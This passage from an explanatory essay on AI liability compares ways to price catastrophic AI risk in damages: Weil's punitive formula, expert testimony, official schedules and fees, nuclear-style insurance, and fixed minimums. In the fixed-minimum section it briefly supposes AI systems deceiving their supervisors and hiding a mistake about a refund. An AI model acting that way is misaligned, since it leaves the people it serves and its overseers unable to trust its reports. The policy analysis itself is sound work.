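The limit of nine times compensation, which *State Farm* described as a rough guide, would make most of these disputes irrelevant. The award would be $90 million whether the catastrophic risk was valued at $90 million or $20 billion, so a developer would gain nothing by reducing the risk from $20 billion to $90 million. Bankruptcy creates the same problem, but at a much higher amount. The developer could still reduce its bill by doing less compensable harm, but Weil designed the formula to avoid rewarding that alone.

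### Experts in each trial

Under Weil's approach, each side would call its own experts and the jury would decide between them. This requires no new institution, and the jurors would hear evidence about the particular system. They would probably also hear the most extreme estimates. With the ten experts above, the plaintiffs would call the one who says 2 percent, which implies an award of $20 billion, and the developer would call one who says 0.01 percent, which implies $100 million. The jurors might never learn that nine of the ten were on one side. A judge could appoint a neutral expert, but would have to choose one without knowing which experts were right.

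Plaintiffs may also have trouble finding witnesses. Weil names METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, as examples of who might evaluate catastrophic risks. Ramakrishnan points out that many such organisations employ former staff of the leading developers, some of whom may still own shares in them, and depend on those developers for access to their systems. An evaluator that testifies for a plaintiff could lose that access.

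Juries in separate trials could also make the defendant pay for the same risk more than once. If a drug trial participant in Ohio and a hospital in Texas sue over the same model, each jury is supposed to award only its plaintiff's share of N. That share depends on the total compensable harm, which nobody knows until the last case is over. The juries may also choose different values of N for the same model.

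### An official schedule

An official schedule would let the government settle the numbers once. A state could test them in a hearing with cross-examination, as Minnesota's utility commission did with the cost of carbon in the mid-2010s, and then apply them in every case. A legislature could also require juries to use a formula. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one that raises the damages by a set multiple for each item on a checklist of dangerous features. If the multiple were 3, damages would be 81 times the base for a system with four of the features and 243 times for a system with five, so counting one disputed feature would triple the award. Weil considers the formula arbitrary because it weights all the features equally and many of them are matters of degree.

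Trout would use a schedule without waiting for a lawsuit. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run, and in return the government would cover the losses from a disaster. Independent experts and the developers would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Respondents receive a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent of respondents say that the risk is above 0.1 percent and the group had predicted 15 percent, those who said so receive the bonus.

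In theory, an honest answer then earns the largest expected bonus, as long as respondents believe that enough of the others are honest. Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent. The method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, though, so experts' honest answers can still be poor guesses.

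The fee has a large advantage over Weil's award because it doesn't depend on a near miss. A developer whose system never causes a small accident still pays for the risk of a large one. But the fee must be higher for careless developers than for careful ones, and Trout's sample survey question covers only the risk from a model trained with a given amount of compute. A fee based only on compute would have the same fault that Trout criticises in the fees American nuclear plants paid for government cover, which depended only on each plant's power output.

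Nuclear power also offers a model for sharing losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the American scheme, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. It recommends a similar scheme for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that a well-designed government backstop could work like a tax on uninsurable risk, while a poor one would create severe moral hazard, with companies taking more risks because someone else bears the loss. Weil opposes the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. As Trout acknowledges, even the government couldn't pay for an extinction,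 but a developer would have paid its fee beforehand.

A schedule that an agency issues on its own could be withdrawn as quickly as the federal carbon values were in 2025. Developers with pending cases would have a strong interest in that.

### A fixed minimum

A legislature could avoid most of the estimation by setting a minimum charge, as the Brazilian protocol did with $5 a ton. It might require at least $50 million in punitive damages whenever a jury finds that a system caused harm by deceiving its supervisors. The jury would decide whether the deception caused the harm, without having to price a catastrophe. As in Brazil, a minimum would also make awards more consistent and easier to predict.

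The weakness is that the charge wouldn't depend on the risk. A developer would owe the same $50 million whether its system was a customer service program that hid a mistake about a refund or one that could disable a power grid. The legislature could set different minimums for more capable systems, but as it added categories, the minimums would come to resemble an official schedule and require the same estimates. The minimum could also become the usual award, as $5 largely did in Brazil. Due process review would still apply when the plaintiff's own loss was small.

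California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, but it limits financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Weil's figure of $2 billion is 2,000 times that limit.

The three methods can also be combined. A statute could fix the size of the loss, the discount rate and the method for averaging expert opinions, and leave the jury to decide only how likely the catastrophe was, perhaps by choosing among a few probability bands. If the loss were $1 trillion, bands of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent would give awards of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, so an error of one band would change the award tenfold. In the AXRP interview, Weil welcomes a formula that leaves juries with a narrow task, but says that researchers don't yet know how to write one whose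 inputs a jury could estimate easily.
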